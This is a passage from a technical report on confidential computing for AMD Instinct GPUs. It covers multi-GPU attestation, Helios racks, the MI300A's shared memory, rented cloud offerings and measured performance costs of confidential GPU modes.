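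- **No encryption.** The tenant must trust the switch hardware, its software and the operator's use of Fabric Manager. Several companies may be involved. The switch chips are Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, and HPE sells a Helios switch that it developed with Broadcom, according to ITPro's *HPE and AMD reveal first Helios offering for cloud service providers*.
- **Encryption without integrity.** The switches cannot read the data but can corrupt it.
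- **Encryption with integrity and replay protection, under keys that only the tenant's GPUs hold.** The switches can still delay or drop packets and observe how much data each GPU sends, but the tenant need not trust them with the data.

On its Helios page, AMD advertises "continuous attestation at every layer", which might include the switches. It does not explain how a tenant would obtain or check evidence about a switch.

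Some future switches may need to read the data. The UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 Specification Webinar* (April 2025) listed a specification for in-network collectives as work in progress. Switches would then carry out operations such as an all-reduce themselves. A switch cannot add up encrypted activations without the keys, so a tenant using this feature would have to trust the switches or do without encryption from GPU to GPU.

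### Admitting eight GPUs to one guest

Suppose a tenant wants all eight GPUs of an MI350X server in one guest, and that the GPUs support TDISP, which AMD has not documented. The host and guest would have to protect eight PCIe links and 28 Infinity Fabric links:

1. The host connects the ASP to each GPU, which creates eight SPDM sessions and eight sets of IDE streams.
2. The host binds eight TDIs to the guest, each with its own guest device ID and with firmware updates blocked.
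3. The guest compares 24 digests, three for each GPU, and validates the eight certificate chains. It also checks that the chains belong to eight different GPUs. Otherwise, the host could supply eight virtual functions of a single GPU.
4. The guest checks that each GPU accepts traffic only from the other seven and that all 28 links have encryption and integrity protection.
5. The guest requests its guest report as it would for one GPU, but the hash in the report covers the evidence from all eight, in a fixed order.
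6. The server checks everything and releases the key to the weights. The guest then opens its private memory to the GPUs and loads the model.

The guest should not open its memory to any GPU until all eight have passed. A single bad GPU could reach all of the guest's private memory and might also read neighbouring GPUs' memory over the mesh.

Nothing AMD has published lets a guest carry out step 4. The interface report describes a TDI's register ranges, and the SEV-TIO commands set up encryption only between a GPU and the processor. AMD could report the state of the Infinity Fabric links in the GPU's measurements, because the device maker decides what those contain. The GPU's firmware would also have to treat the link settings as locked while a TDI is in use.

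Eight valid sets of evidence prove that the guest has eight genuine GPUs, but not that the GPU at the other end of a particular link is one of them. To prove that, each pair of GPUs could agree on a key and sign the exchange with their certified keys. Alternatively, the guest could generate 28 keys, one for each pair, and write each key to both GPUs through their protected registers. A single key for the whole group would be simpler, but any GPU could then impersonate another.

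### A Helios rack needs 18 guests

A Helios tray has one processor and four GPUs, and a VM cannot span two servers, so one guest can have at most four MI455X GPUs. A job that uses all 72 GPUs in the rack needs at least 18 guests. The tenant's key server would have to check a report from each guest and evidence from each GPU before it released the weights.

The guests also have to trust one another. At Hot Chips, AMD showed how a program on one tray can export a buffer in GPU memory for a program on another tray to use directly. The exporting GPU then receives reads and writes from another guest's GPU, and the ASP in the exporting GPU's server has no record of that other GPU. The key server could solve part of this by giving all 18 guests a signed list of approved GPUs. If every pair of GPUs had its own key, the 72 GPUs would need 2,556 keys, and the guests would have to renew them all without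 interrupting the job.

In its July sales document, AMD advertises "secure multi-GPU scaling" for Helios, but it does not describe a procedure for attesting a group.

The smallest vPod is a whole tray, so if an operator puts two tenants' guests on one tray, the switches cannot separate their GPUs by vPod. The tenants then have to rely on the GPUs themselves for isolation.

### When one GPU fails or changes

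If one GPU in an eight-GPU guest detects a fault, its TDI enters the Error state. The other seven can keep running, but the model stops because every all-reduce needs a contribution from each GPU. If an access check fails on the processor's side, the ASID fence can cut off all eight GPUs at once.

After a reset, the host can bind the same GPU again. The guest then has to repeat its checks on that GPU, have the other seven discard the keys they shared with it, and obtain a new guest report, because the old report covers a group that no longer exists. If all eight GPUs shared one key, they would all need a new key. The guest already has the weights by then, so its own software must stop the job whenever the group changes.

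Helios can survive many network faults without a restart. In a blog post on CDNA 5, AMD says bandwidth falls by about 3% when one link fails, 8% when one switch fails and 17% when a tray of two switches fails. The GPUs' DMA engines reroute their traffic automatically. Rerouting should not require new attestation if each pair of GPUs has its own keys, because the encryption between them does not depend on which switch carries the ciphertext.

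A GPU fault affects only the vPod that contains that GPU, and the workload there restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. A training job's checkpoint includes the weights, so the guest must encrypt it before writing it to storage that the operator controls.

### Direct traffic to network cards

A job that spans several servers also sends data between GPUs through network cards. The cloud provider Crusoe gives each ordinary VM on its MI355X servers eight GPUs, virtual functions of AMD's Pollara 400 network cards, and local NVMe drives. The network cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which moves data between machines without copying it through the processor. On such servers, a network card can read GPU memory directly through a PCIe switch.

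Crusoe says support for ATS, which lets devices cache address translations, is a key enabler of its setup. But a confidential VM cannot use ATS to send data directly between devices, because the fixed bind options in the 2025 preview of SEV-TIO do not allow it.

The guest has two slower options. If the network card supports TDISP, the guest can admit it as a second kind of TDI and have the GPU and the card exchange data through private memory. Alternatively, the guest can leave the card untrusted and encrypt the data before copying it to shared memory.

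If AMD permitted direct transfers in a later revision, the tenant would have to trust more components. The RMP would not check these transfers, so the GPU would have to accept requests only from the guest's virtual function on the card. The GPU and the card would also need an IDE stream between them, because the streams the ASP currently sets up end at the processor. A flaw in the card's firmware could then expose GPU memory.

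PCIe encryption ends at the network card, so the data needs separate protection on the network. Ultra Ethernet, a standard for AI and scientific networks, has its own security layer for this, described in Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*. If the card does the encrypting, it handles the plaintext and the tenant must trust it. The Pollara 400 can perform AES-GCM, but according to DPDK's *IONIC Crypto Driver* documentation, the driver runs only on the card's own processors and does not yet support access from the host. A guest could avoid trusting the card by encrypting on the GPU, though this would use some computing time.

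In Helios, the network cards connect to the GPUs over UALink, so data can leave a GPU for the network without crossing PCIe. SEV-TIO's published rules do not cover this route. AMD advertises Trusted I/O for its network cards too, but it does not explain how a guest would admit a card that is connected through a GPU.

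## The MI300A, where CPU and GPU share one memory

The MI300A is an accelerated processing unit (APU), AMD's term for a package that contains both a CPU and a GPU. The two share the same physical memory. SEV-TIO, however, was designed for devices that reach the processor's memory over a PCIe link. AMD has published no method for admitting the MI300A's GPU into a confidential VM, and its documents do not establish whether the chip can run a confidential VM.

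### One package, one pool of memory

In its data sheet for the MI300A, AMD (2025) gives these figures for each package:

| Part | Figure |
|---|---|
| CPU | 24 Zen 4 cores in three dies |
| GPU | 228 compute units in six dies |
| Memory | 128 GB of HBM3 |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 5.3 TB per second |
| Last-level cache, shared by CPU and GPU | 256 MB |
| External links | Eight, at 128 GB per second each, counting both directions |

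The memory consists of eight stacks inside the package. Four I/O dies connect the stacks to the compute dies over Infinity Fabric (Wahlgren, Schieffer and colleagues, 2025, *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs*). Access is coherent, so the GPU reads the value a CPU core has just written even if it is still in the core's cache.

A typical server has four MI300A packages. Each one uses six of its external links to connect to the other three over Infinity Fabric, and a seventh as a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link for a network card or another device. According to AMD, the Infinity Fabric links give each package 384 GB per second of direct bandwidth to the others, far less than the 5.3 TB per second of its own memory.

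### What shared memory simplifies and what it makes harder

Traffic between the CPU and GPU stays inside the package, so an attacker cannot tap it with a probe on the circuit board or redirect it through a PCIe switch. IDE is therefore much less necessary for this traffic.

Programs also no longer have to copy data from host memory to GPU memory. Wahlgren and colleagues converted six scientific programs to use a single buffer for both processors. The converted programs used up to 44% less memory and, with the researchers' porting methods, ran at least as fast as the originals. Older programs still work, but their copy commands now move data from one part of the HBM to another.

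A confidential VM on the MI300A could still need a bounce buffer even though the CPU and GPU share one memory, because the need depends on whether the GPU may access the VM's private pages. If the hardware blocked that access, the guest would have to copy its data into shared pages, as it does for a GPU on a PCIe card.

Data would be more exposed than on a discrete PCIe GPU, which keeps weights and intermediate results in its own memory during a job and can restrict access to that memory. The MI300A's GPU has no separate memory, and AMD's monitoring tool reports its video memory as "N/A", according to AMD's MI300A tuning guide (2024). The weights, activations and results would have to stay in shared pages for the entire job, where host software could read them at any time.

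Keeping the GPU out of private memory would therefore protect the guest's other data but not the model. To protect the model, the hardware has to let the GPU use private pages directly, with the guest's key and an ownership check on each access.

### Evidence on SEV-SNP support

AMD does not mention SEV or memory encryption in the MI300A data sheet. The chip has the same generation of CPU cores as the EPYC 9004, which supports SEV-SNP, but this does not prove that the MI300A supports it too. SEV-SNP also depends on the memory controllers, the ASP firmware and the IOMMU, and AMD may have configured these differently for the MI300A.

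The best evidence in favour comes from GIGABYTE, whose manual for the four-socket G383-R80 server describes these BIOS settings:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| SEV-SNP Support | Enable |
| SMEE, which controls memory encryption | Auto |
| SNP Memory (RMP Table) Coverage | Auto |
| SEV-ES ASID Space Limit | 1 |
| IOMMU | Disabled |

The BIOS menu is at least partly specific to the MI300A, since it has temperature limits for the GPU dies and the HBM. But it also offers configurations with up to 10 CPU dies, and the MI300A has three. The SEV settings could likewise be left over from a menu for EPYC processors, so their presence doesn't show that the hardware supports them.

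The defaults would prevent SEV-SNP guests from running in any case, because SEV-SNP needs the IOMMU, which is off. If the ASID limit is the same boundary as the one in the Dell manual described earlier, a value of 1 also leaves no ASIDs for SEV-SNP guests.

AMD's security bulletins seem at first to point the other way. In its bulletin of February 2025, AMD (2025) lists the MI300A as "Not affected" by three flaws that concern confidential VMs:

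- CVE-2023-31352, a bug in the SEV firmware that may let an attacker read unencrypted memory
- CVE-2023-20582, which may let an attacker bypass the IOMMU's RMP checks by means of invalid page table entries
- CVE-2023-20581, another way to bypass the IOMMU's RMP checks

The MI300A's listing as unaffected by all three flaws does not prove that it lacks SEV-SNP. A chip without the feature would be immune, but AMD also lists its third-generation EPYC processors, which support SEV-SNP, as unaffected. On fourth-generation EPYC, the firmware bug matters only if the server has memory attached through CXL, a separate interconnect. A similarly narrow condition could explain the MI300A's entries.

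The May 2026 bulletin has the same limitation. It lists CVE-2025-61972, which affects SEV-SNP, for the EPYC 9004 and 9005 but not for the MI300A (AMD, 2026). The MI300A may be missing from the list because it lacks SEV-SNP or because its firmware does not contain the bug.

AMD probably does not offer confidential VMs as a supported feature of the MI300A. This is an inference, mainly from what AMD leaves out. It is consistent with the requirements of Linux distributions such as SUSE, which asks for a third-generation or newer EPYC processor to run SEV-SNP guests.

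The MI300A probably lacks SEV-TIO, because AMD first lists Trusted I/O for the EPYC 9005, which came after the Zen 4 generation. This is also an inference, though there is less doubt about it. If it is correct, a guest on an MI300A could not admit a network card through TDISP either.

An owner can test for SEV-SNP by enabling the IOMMU in the BIOS and searching the Linux kernel log for "SNP". In the kernel code by AMD's Ashish Kalra, Linux first checks whether the processor has SEV-SNP and, if it does not, skips the remaining checks without logging a message. An error about the IOMMU's SNP support would therefore mean that Linux had found SEV-SNP in the CPU. If no message appears, the processor may lack SEV-SNP, but the kernel build or another BIOS setting could also be the cause.

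### Whether the GPU's accesses pass an RMP check

AMD advises MI300A owners to leave the IOMMU off for best performance. Its tuning guide includes a test for this, which checks that the BIOS table describing the IOMMUs is absent.

Linux does not enable SEV-SNP in that configuration. Kalra's code leaves it disabled if the IOMMU is off or in passthrough mode, where devices use physical addresses without translation. Hegde (2024) later replaced the passthrough condition with a requirement for a particular page table format, but the IOMMU must still be on. So an MI300A server set up as AMD recommends cannot run SEV-SNP guests under Linux, regardless of what the chip supports.

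AMD's advice also shows that the GPU can reach the HBM without the IOMMU, because the GPU works with the IOMMU off. The GPU translates addresses with its own page table, and Infinity Fabric carries its requests to the memory channels. In this configuration, the IOMMU cannot check the GPU's requests against the RMP.

AMD does not document whether the GPU's requests to HBM pass through the IOMMU when it is on, or whether another unit could perform the RMP check. An owner could not settle this by checking the kernel log, which would show only that the CPU and IOMMU support SEV-SNP.

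If the GPU's writes skip the RMP check, a hostile host could run its own GPU program to overwrite a confidential VM's private pages, even if that VM never uses the GPU. Encryption alone would not prevent this. AMD would have to prevent such writes before it could offer any guest on the MI300A the full protection of SEV-SNP.

### Assigning the GPU to a virtual machine

Although the GPU has no PCIe link to the CPU, Linux detects it as a PCI device. A hypervisor could in principle assign it to a guest like any other device, but AMD's documentation is inconsistent about whether this works.

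In the data sheet, AMD advertises SR-IOV with up to three partitions of 24 GB each, which accounts for 72 of the 128 GB of memory. AMD does not explain how the rest is used, though the host and the CPU side of the guests would need some of it.

AMD's software documentation does not support this claim:

- In its partitioning guide, AMD lists only one mode for the MI300A, in which the GPU and its memory remain undivided.
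- AMD's *Getting started with Virtualization* names the Instinct GPUs that officially support its SR-IOV software. The MI300X and MI325X are on the list, but the MI300A is not.
- AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026), from October, have a table of supported VM configurations. The MI300A is missing from it, both for SR-IOV and for passthrough, which gives a guest the whole GPU.

The same notes list the firmware versions the MI300A needs, so the ROCm release does support the chip, and the omission concerns only virtualization. In November, AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026) announced wider virtualization support for Instinct GPUs, so a buyer should check the current table.

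As of ROCm 10.1.0, AMD did not support assigning the MI300A's GPU to an ordinary VM, let alone a confidential one. The SR-IOV entry in the data sheet probably describes what the hardware can do rather than what AMD's software supports, but this is an inference.

Even if AMD added support, the MI300A's GPU would not meet the published conditions for SEV-TIO. The ASP must reject a device that cannot set up IDE streams, which run over a PCIe link, and this GPU has no such link.

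### One page under today's documented behaviour

AMD documents no VM that uses this GPU, so the documented case involves an ordinary program running directly on the server. Suppose the program stores some model weights in one page of memory:

1. The program reserves memory with `malloc`, the standard C function. Linux sets aside a range of addresses but no physical page yet.
2. A CPU core writes the weights. This causes a page fault, so Linux picks a free page in the HBM and records it in the system page table, which the CPU uses.
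3. The GPU tries to read the same address. It cannot use the system page table, and its own table has no entry for the page.
4. The GPU waits while Linux copies the entry into the GPU's page table, and then tries again. This requires a feature called XNACK, which is off by default. Without it, the program has to reserve the memory through AMD's own functions or register it with the GPU in advance.
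5. Infinity Fabric carries the read to the right memory channel. If a CPU cache has a newer copy of the data, the coherence hardware makes sure that the GPU gets that copy.

The program never copies the weights, but the host's operating system controls both the CPU's and the GPU's page tables, so it can read the page that holds the weights or give another GPU program access to it. With the IOMMU off, the GPU's page table is the only documented limit on which pages the GPU can read.

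If the program ran in an SEV-SNP guest instead, an RMP check would block the GPU's read of the private page, but whether the hardware makes this check is undocumented. Without the check, the GPU would presumably receive ciphertext, because it can't use the guest's key. Both outcomes are inferences from how SEV-SNP treats other devices. To get a correct result, the guest would have to move the weights to a shared page, where the host could read them.

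### The same page under a confidential design

AMD has not published a design that would keep the page confidential. One possibility is to apply the rules of SEV-TIO to accesses inside the package:

1. The hypervisor assigns a page of HBM to the guest in the RMP, and the guest validates it.
2. A CPU core writes the weights. The memory controller encrypts them with the guest's key when they leave the cache.
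3. The guest checks evidence about the GPU and asks the ASP to admit it. The ASP records the guest's ASID for the GPU in a table that the host cannot change, much like an SDTE.
4. The guest's driver enters the page's guest address in the GPU's page table. When the GPU reads the page, a second unit uses the host's page tables to find the physical address.
5. The hardware looks up the RMP entry and checks the owner, the guest address and the Validated bit.
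6. The read continues to the memory controller with the guest's ASID, which selects the key to decrypt the weights.

The caches need the same protection. Data in a CPU cache is not encrypted, so if the cache could serve a coherent read without checking the ASID, the GPU could receive another guest's plaintext. The 256 MB cache shared by the CPU and GPU would also need this check if it held decrypted data, but AMD does not document whether that cache sits before or after the encryption engines.

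Encryption speed should not be a serious obstacle. Each of the HBM's 128 channels carries about 41 gigabytes per second at peak. AMD already encrypts the DDR5-4800 channels on the EPYC 9004, which carry 38.4 gigabytes per second each.

The ownership checks would be harder to do at full speed. At 5.3 terabytes per second, the GPU can read 1.3 billion 4-kilobyte pages every second, and looking up each page's RMP entry in memory would slow it down. The hardware would have to either cache the results of recent checks or use larger pages. With 2-megabyte pages, the number would fall to about 2.5 million per second. AMD's GPUs already cache address translations, and one cached entry can cover a long run of adjacent pages. But the hardware would have to discard a cached check as soon as the hypervisor changed the corresponding RMP entry.

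The design would also have to handle pages that Linux allocates only on first use. Under SEV-TIO, a failed translation cuts off all of a guest's devices behind the same root complex. On the MI300A, however, missing pages are normal when XNACK is on. The hardware would therefore have to let the GPU wait for the page, or the host would have to pin all the guest's memory in advance.

Attestation and data erasure would be easier than with a discrete GPU. If the ASP in the package also controlled the GPU's firmware, it could include the firmware in the guest report, and the guest would not need separate evidence from a device across a link. The guest's weights and results would be encrypted in HBM under the guest's key, so destroying the key would make them unreadable. The GPU would only have to clear its caches, registers and other internal storage before its next user.

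These advantages would be smaller for a guest that used all four packages. A GPU's request to a neighbouring package would have to carry the guest's ASID over an Infinity Fabric link. These links run across the circuit board, so they would need encryption, as well as integrity protection so that the receiving package could detect tampering. GIGABYTE's BIOS menu has a setting for encrypting the links, but its default is "Auto", and the manual does not explain what that means on an MI300A.

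### How people use the chip

The best-known MI300A system is El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It has 44,544 of the chips, according to Wahlgren and colleagues, enough for 11,136 servers with four each. Companies can also buy the chip in GIGABYTE's G383 series of servers, according to its *AMD Instinct™ MI350 Series Platform* page.

El Capitan probably runs its programs on bare metal, without a hypervisor. This is an inference from AMD's documentation, in which AMD recommends leaving the IOMMU off and provides no VM configuration for the MI300A. A hypervisor would also add overhead to a machine built for speed.

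Supercomputing centres have less use for confidential VMs than cloud customers do. A national laboratory runs its own machine and trusts its administrators with the data. It can protect sensitive work by controlling who enters the building, who has an account and which networks the machine connects to. Confidential VMs could still limit the damage from a dishonest administrator or a compromised host, but this is a weaker reason to redesign the chip's memory system than a cloud provider would have.

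AMD's next Instinct product for supercomputers, the MI430X, is a separate GPU that AMD will pair with EPYC processors. Although it is sometimes described as the MI300A's successor, a solution for the MI300A's shared memory would not apply to it directly.

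## What can be run or rented today

No cloud provider appears to rent out an Instinct GPU that a confidential VM can admit through SEV-TIO. Several offer Instinct GPUs without this protection, but because AMD promotes "Confidential AI" on its processors, a buyer could assume that a rented Instinct GPU includes it. To judge an offer, a buyer needs to know which processor the host has and how data reaches the GPU.

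### What "Confidential AI" can mean

AMD writes on its "AMD Confidential AI" page that protection has to extend from the CPU to storage, network devices and AI accelerators, and presents TDISP as the open protocol for doing so. AMD names EPYC and Ryzen PRO processors there but no Instinct GPU.

AMD's *The Confidential Computing Revolution*, a brochure for business customers, makes a stronger claim, describing TDISP support in the EPYC 9005 as "ready for deployment". That support covers only the processor's half of the connection. None of the brochure's three case studies mentions a GPU. BMW Group moved the directory that handles its staff logins to confidential VMs on Azure. Zonar, a fleet management company, runs its European workloads on Google Cloud. BeeKeeperAI, also on Azure, lets AI developers run their models on other organisations' data.

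A seller could use "confidential AI" for any of these arrangements:

- The model runs on the processor's own cores inside a confidential VM. SEV-SNP protects the weights and the data, but a large model would run slowly.
- The model runs on a GPU attached to a confidential VM, and the data passes through shared memory, where the operator can read it.
- The confidential VM admits the GPU through SEV-TIO.

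AMD says in a footnote to its SEV sales brief that server makers or cloud providers must enable the security features, and that buyers should ask them about support.

### Where Instinct GPUs are for rent

| Service | GPUs | Host processor | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure ND MI300X v5 | 8 MI300X | Two 4th-generation Intel Xeons | VM |
| Oracle BM.GPU.MI300X.8 | 8 MI300X | Two 56-core Intel Xeons | Bare metal |
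| Oracle BM.GPU.MI355X.8 | 8 MI355X | AMD EPYC, 128 cores in total | Bare metal |
| Azure ND MI455X v7 (upcoming) | MI455X in Helios racks | AMD EPYC | VM |

Microsoft and Oracle both list fourth-generation Intel Xeon (Sapphire Rapids) hosts for their MI300X services. SEV is built into AMD's processors, so no BIOS setting or firmware update can add it to these servers. Intel has its own technology for confidential VMs, TDX, but a buyer would need separate evidence that the provider had enabled it and that it worked with an MI300X.

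Oracle's MI355X service is more promising. Oracle's launch announcement lists the host CPU as a 5th-generation EPYC (the 9005 series), but a later technical post describes the same hosts as "AMD EPYC 9004/9005-series". The EPYC 9004 does not support SEV-TIO, so a customer would need the exact model number to rule it out.

Oracle rents both of its services as bare metal. The customer gets the whole server and runs the host software, so there is no cloud hypervisor for a confidential VM to protect against. The provider still controls the building and the hardware, and usually the server's management controller and firmware updates. A customer could install its own hypervisor and start SEV-SNP guests if the BIOS allowed it. This would make sense for a company that rents servers to run an AI service and wants to prove to its users that its administrators cannot read their prompts.

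Renting a bare-metal server with an EPYC 9005 is also the easiest way to test SEV-TIO without buying hardware. The customer could install Linux 6.19 or later, try to connect the ASP to an MI355X, and see whether the connection succeeds. On a rented VM, only the provider can run that test.

Neither Microsoft nor Oracle appears to document a confidential mode for any of these services. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced the MI455X service for AI inference (running trained models) without mentioning a confidential mode. According to AMD, Oracle planned to open a cluster of 50,000 AMD MI450-series GPUs to the public from the third quarter of 2026. Any confidential service on an MI455X would also have to deal with the GPU's Infinity Fabric host link, which the published SEV-TIO specification does not cover.

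Smaller providers specialise in GPUs. Crusoe's MI355X service uses ordinary VMs. TechRadar's *AMD lands yet another major cloud deal* reports that Vultr ordered "thousands" of MI300X GPUs. AMD also runs the AMD Developer Cloud. The GPU name on a price list does not identify the host processor, so a customer should ask for that as well.

### A confidential VM without SEV-TIO

The operator of an EPYC host without working SEV-TIO can still run an SEV-SNP guest and assign it a physical device through VFIO. *CVM-Store* (2026), a research project on storage for confidential VMs, does this with an NVMe drive. Its setup needs a fourth-generation EPYC or newer and either the standard Linux 7.2 kernel or a 6.18 kernel with custom patches. The researchers mainly used an EPYC 9334.

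This is good evidence that device assignment works for SEV-SNP guests, but a drive is an easier case than a GPU, because the guest can encrypt whatever it stores there. An Instinct GPU in the same position would receive everything as plaintext through bounce buffers, and the operator could read most of what matters:

| Data | Can the operator read it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, keys and records that stay in the guest | No | They remain in private memory |
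| Model weights | Yes | They pass through shared memory and stay in the GPU's memory |
| Prompts and answers | Yes | The guest and the GPU exchange them as numbered tokens, which the model's vocabulary turns back into text |
| Intermediate results | Yes | They are in GPU memory, which host software can read through the GPU's address window |
| Programs and commands for the GPU | Yes | They travel through shared pages and registers |

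The operator could also change any of the data it can read. A guest could not determine whether a wrong answer came from the original model or from altered weights.

The setup still has some value. A web service could keep its customer database and encryption keys in private memory and send the GPU only what each request needs. A compromised host would then expose the requests that pass through the GPU, but not the whole database.

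AMD does not appear to list an Instinct GPU in an SEV-SNP guest as a supported configuration. Its advice to combine the MI350P with "Confidential AI using AMD SEV" may refer to this arrangement, but AMD gives no instructions for it. An engineer who tries it should expect problems in these areas:

- **Memory that both sides use continuously.** Linux copies data into a bounce buffer when a transfer starts and out of it when the transfer ends. That does not work for command queues and completion signals, which the GPU and the processor read and write all the time. The driver has to put these in shared memory from the start.
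- **Programs that give the GPU ordinary pointers.** Some ROCm programs let the GPU read memory that the program allocated for itself. In an SEV-SNP guest that memory is private, so the GPU cannot use it.
- **The size of the bounce buffer.** Linux sets aside a limited pool for all devices. A large model load could exhaust it, and transfers would then fail.

### Why encrypting the stored weights does not help

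Disk encryption and a key server that releases the key only to a verified VM are useful, and a seller may point to both, but neither protects the weights once the GPU needs them.

Suppose the key server checks the guest report and sends the decryption key. The guest reads the encrypted file and decrypts it in private memory, so the operator has still seen only ciphertext. The guest then has to copy the plaintext into shared memory for the GPU, and the operator can copy it from there. This exposure occurs even though the VM is genuine and the key server checked it correctly.

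The guest could instead send the ciphertext and have a program on the GPU decrypt it, but it could send the key only through shared memory or registers, where the operator could read it. A key exchange between the guest and the GPU program would not solve this, because the operator can read and alter the GPU's memory, including the program and its secrets. Even if the key stayed secret, the operator could read the decrypted weights in that memory.

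To close this gap, the GPU needs an identity that the guest can check and a way to block the host from accessing its memory. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs have both, and SEV-TIO requires both for a GPU to be trusted.

### What confidential GPUs cost in practice

No one appears to have published measurements of an Instinct GPU in an SEV-SNP guest. The best available figures are for NVIDIA GPUs, which also use bounce buffers in confidential mode but encrypt the data in them. The two most detailed studies used hosts with Intel TDX.

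Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with and without confidential mode on the same machine. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented a single H100 from Google Cloud. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, also used one H100, but made it switch repeatedly between several models. The table gives each loss as a share of the throughput without confidential mode:

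| Study | GPUs | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 | Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | The same model, tuned software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Serving Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Training | 10–13% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Serving Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% |
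| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Serving Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | Switching between models | 31–41% |

Wang and colleagues report larger figures for their two models, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the confidential throughput. Their figures measure the extra capacity a service needs, so one that needs 100 ordinary H100s for Mistral-7B would need about 118 in confidential mode. Users would also notice a delay, as the time to the first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for the larger model.

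The wide range in the table comes mostly from software. A GPU serving a language model produces one token per request at each step, and the host copies the token back. Ordinary serving software lets the GPU start the next step during this short copy. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode forces the GPU to wait for the copy to finish, and its utilisation fell from 74% to 57% in their busiest test of Qwen3-8B. Patches that moved the copy to a separate worker removed nearly all of the loss in a test with a different model, Qwen2.5-72B.

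Submitting a command to the GPU also took longer in confidential mode, 15.7 microseconds compared with 3.45 without it. One model needed about 185 submissions per step, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.51. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of operations in advance and submitting it all at once.

Only some of these slowdowns would affect an Instinct GPU with plain bounce buffers. The guest would not encrypt its copies or commands, so it would avoid the encryption work and the slower submissions. It would still have to make the extra copies, and the GPU might still have to wait for them. A customer's workload could therefore run noticeably slower without any added protection for the model.

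SEV-TIO should avoid both the extra copies and the encryption on processor cores, because the hardware encrypts the PCIe link. A loss of a few percent on large transfers is plausible, but nobody has published a test with an Instinct GPU to confirm it.

### Loading a 400 GB model

Loading is where the difference between the two paths is greatest. Suppose the guest has 400 gigabytes of decrypted weights in private memory and sends them to one or more GPUs. The rates below are those Asad and Grunseid measured for a B200:

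| Path | Rate per GPU | Through one GPU's link | Split equally among eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted bounce buffer, faster result | 10 GB/s | 40 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Encrypted bounce buffer, slower result | 3.5 GB/s | 114 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Direct, without confidential mode | 51.6 GB/s | 7.8 seconds | 1 second |

Asad and Grunseid measured 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another and do not explain the difference, so a buyer should plan for the slower rate until a test on the actual machine shows otherwise. Small transfers were slower still, falling to 0.13 gigabytes per second at 4 kilobytes each.

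More processor threads do not speed up a transfer to one GPU, because NVIDIA's current software encrypts on only one core per GPU. With 16 threads, the rate fell from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second. Adding GPUs does raise the total rate, since each has its own session. The last column assumes that all eight links reach their full rate at the same time.

The direct rate of 51.6 GB/s is realistic for an Instinct GPU on a PCIe 5.0 link. Microsoft gives a nominal rate of 64 GB/s for each MI300X on Azure, which would load the model in 6.3 seconds, but real transfers are always slower. Link encryption under SEV-TIO would add about half a second to the 7.8 seconds in the table, based on the packet overhead calculated earlier for 256-byte payloads.

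Other steps can take longer than the transfer. One core can decrypt at most about 13.9 gigabytes per second with AES-256-GCM, according to Asad and Grunseid, so it would need 29 seconds to decrypt the stored weights. Four cores could keep up with the direct link. Slow storage would delay both paths equally.

Even 114 seconds hardly matters for a service that loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but it matters much more for one that switches between models. This explains why Martínez Ibarra and colleagues found such a large loss, which they attribute mainly to the encryption and decryption involved in loading models onto the GPU.

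### NVIDIA GPUs with AMD hosts

Buyers who need a confidential GPU today can get one from NVIDIA. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, proves its identity, and establishes session keys with the driver in the guest. The driver encrypts data before placing it in a bounce buffer, and the GPU decrypts it internally, so the operator can see the buffer but not the plaintext.

This works without TDISP or SEV-TIO, so the host can have an older EPYC if it runs confidential VMs and both the GPU's maker and the provider support the combination. The drawback is the extra copying and encryption measured above.

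Azure and Google Cloud were the only providers with confidential H100s in production in September 2025, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). *Confidential LLM Inference* also notes that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or protect the NVLink connections between GPUs. Without NVLink protection, confidential data has to travel between GPUs through the host. NVIDIA added both protections in its next generation, Blackwell.

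Google's confidential H100 service runs on Intel TDX, but its newer G4 service uses AMD hosts. G4 combines NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs with 5th-generation EPYC processors and "AMD SEV". The confidential version was in preview in all Google Cloud regions in July, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026).

"AMD SEV" can refer to any of several versions of the technology. A buyer should ask whether a service uses SEV-SNP, because AMD did not design the earlier versions to withstand a hostile hypervisor.

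### Google's TPU 8tx

On 9 November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, an accelerator system that seems to work much as SEV-TIO is meant to. It combines an existing Google AI chip, the TPU 8t, with EPYC 9005 hosts (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Google's other TPU 8t systems use its own Arm processors.

AMD's SEV checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. La Rocco reports in *Google* that Google claims the protection barely reduces performance. This fits a design without bounce buffers, but Google has not published measurements.

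Neither AMD nor Google has publicly confirmed whether the TPU uses TDISP or a scheme of Google's own. AMD's announcement, as reported by Gibson (2026) in *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*, does not mention TDISP, and TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished.

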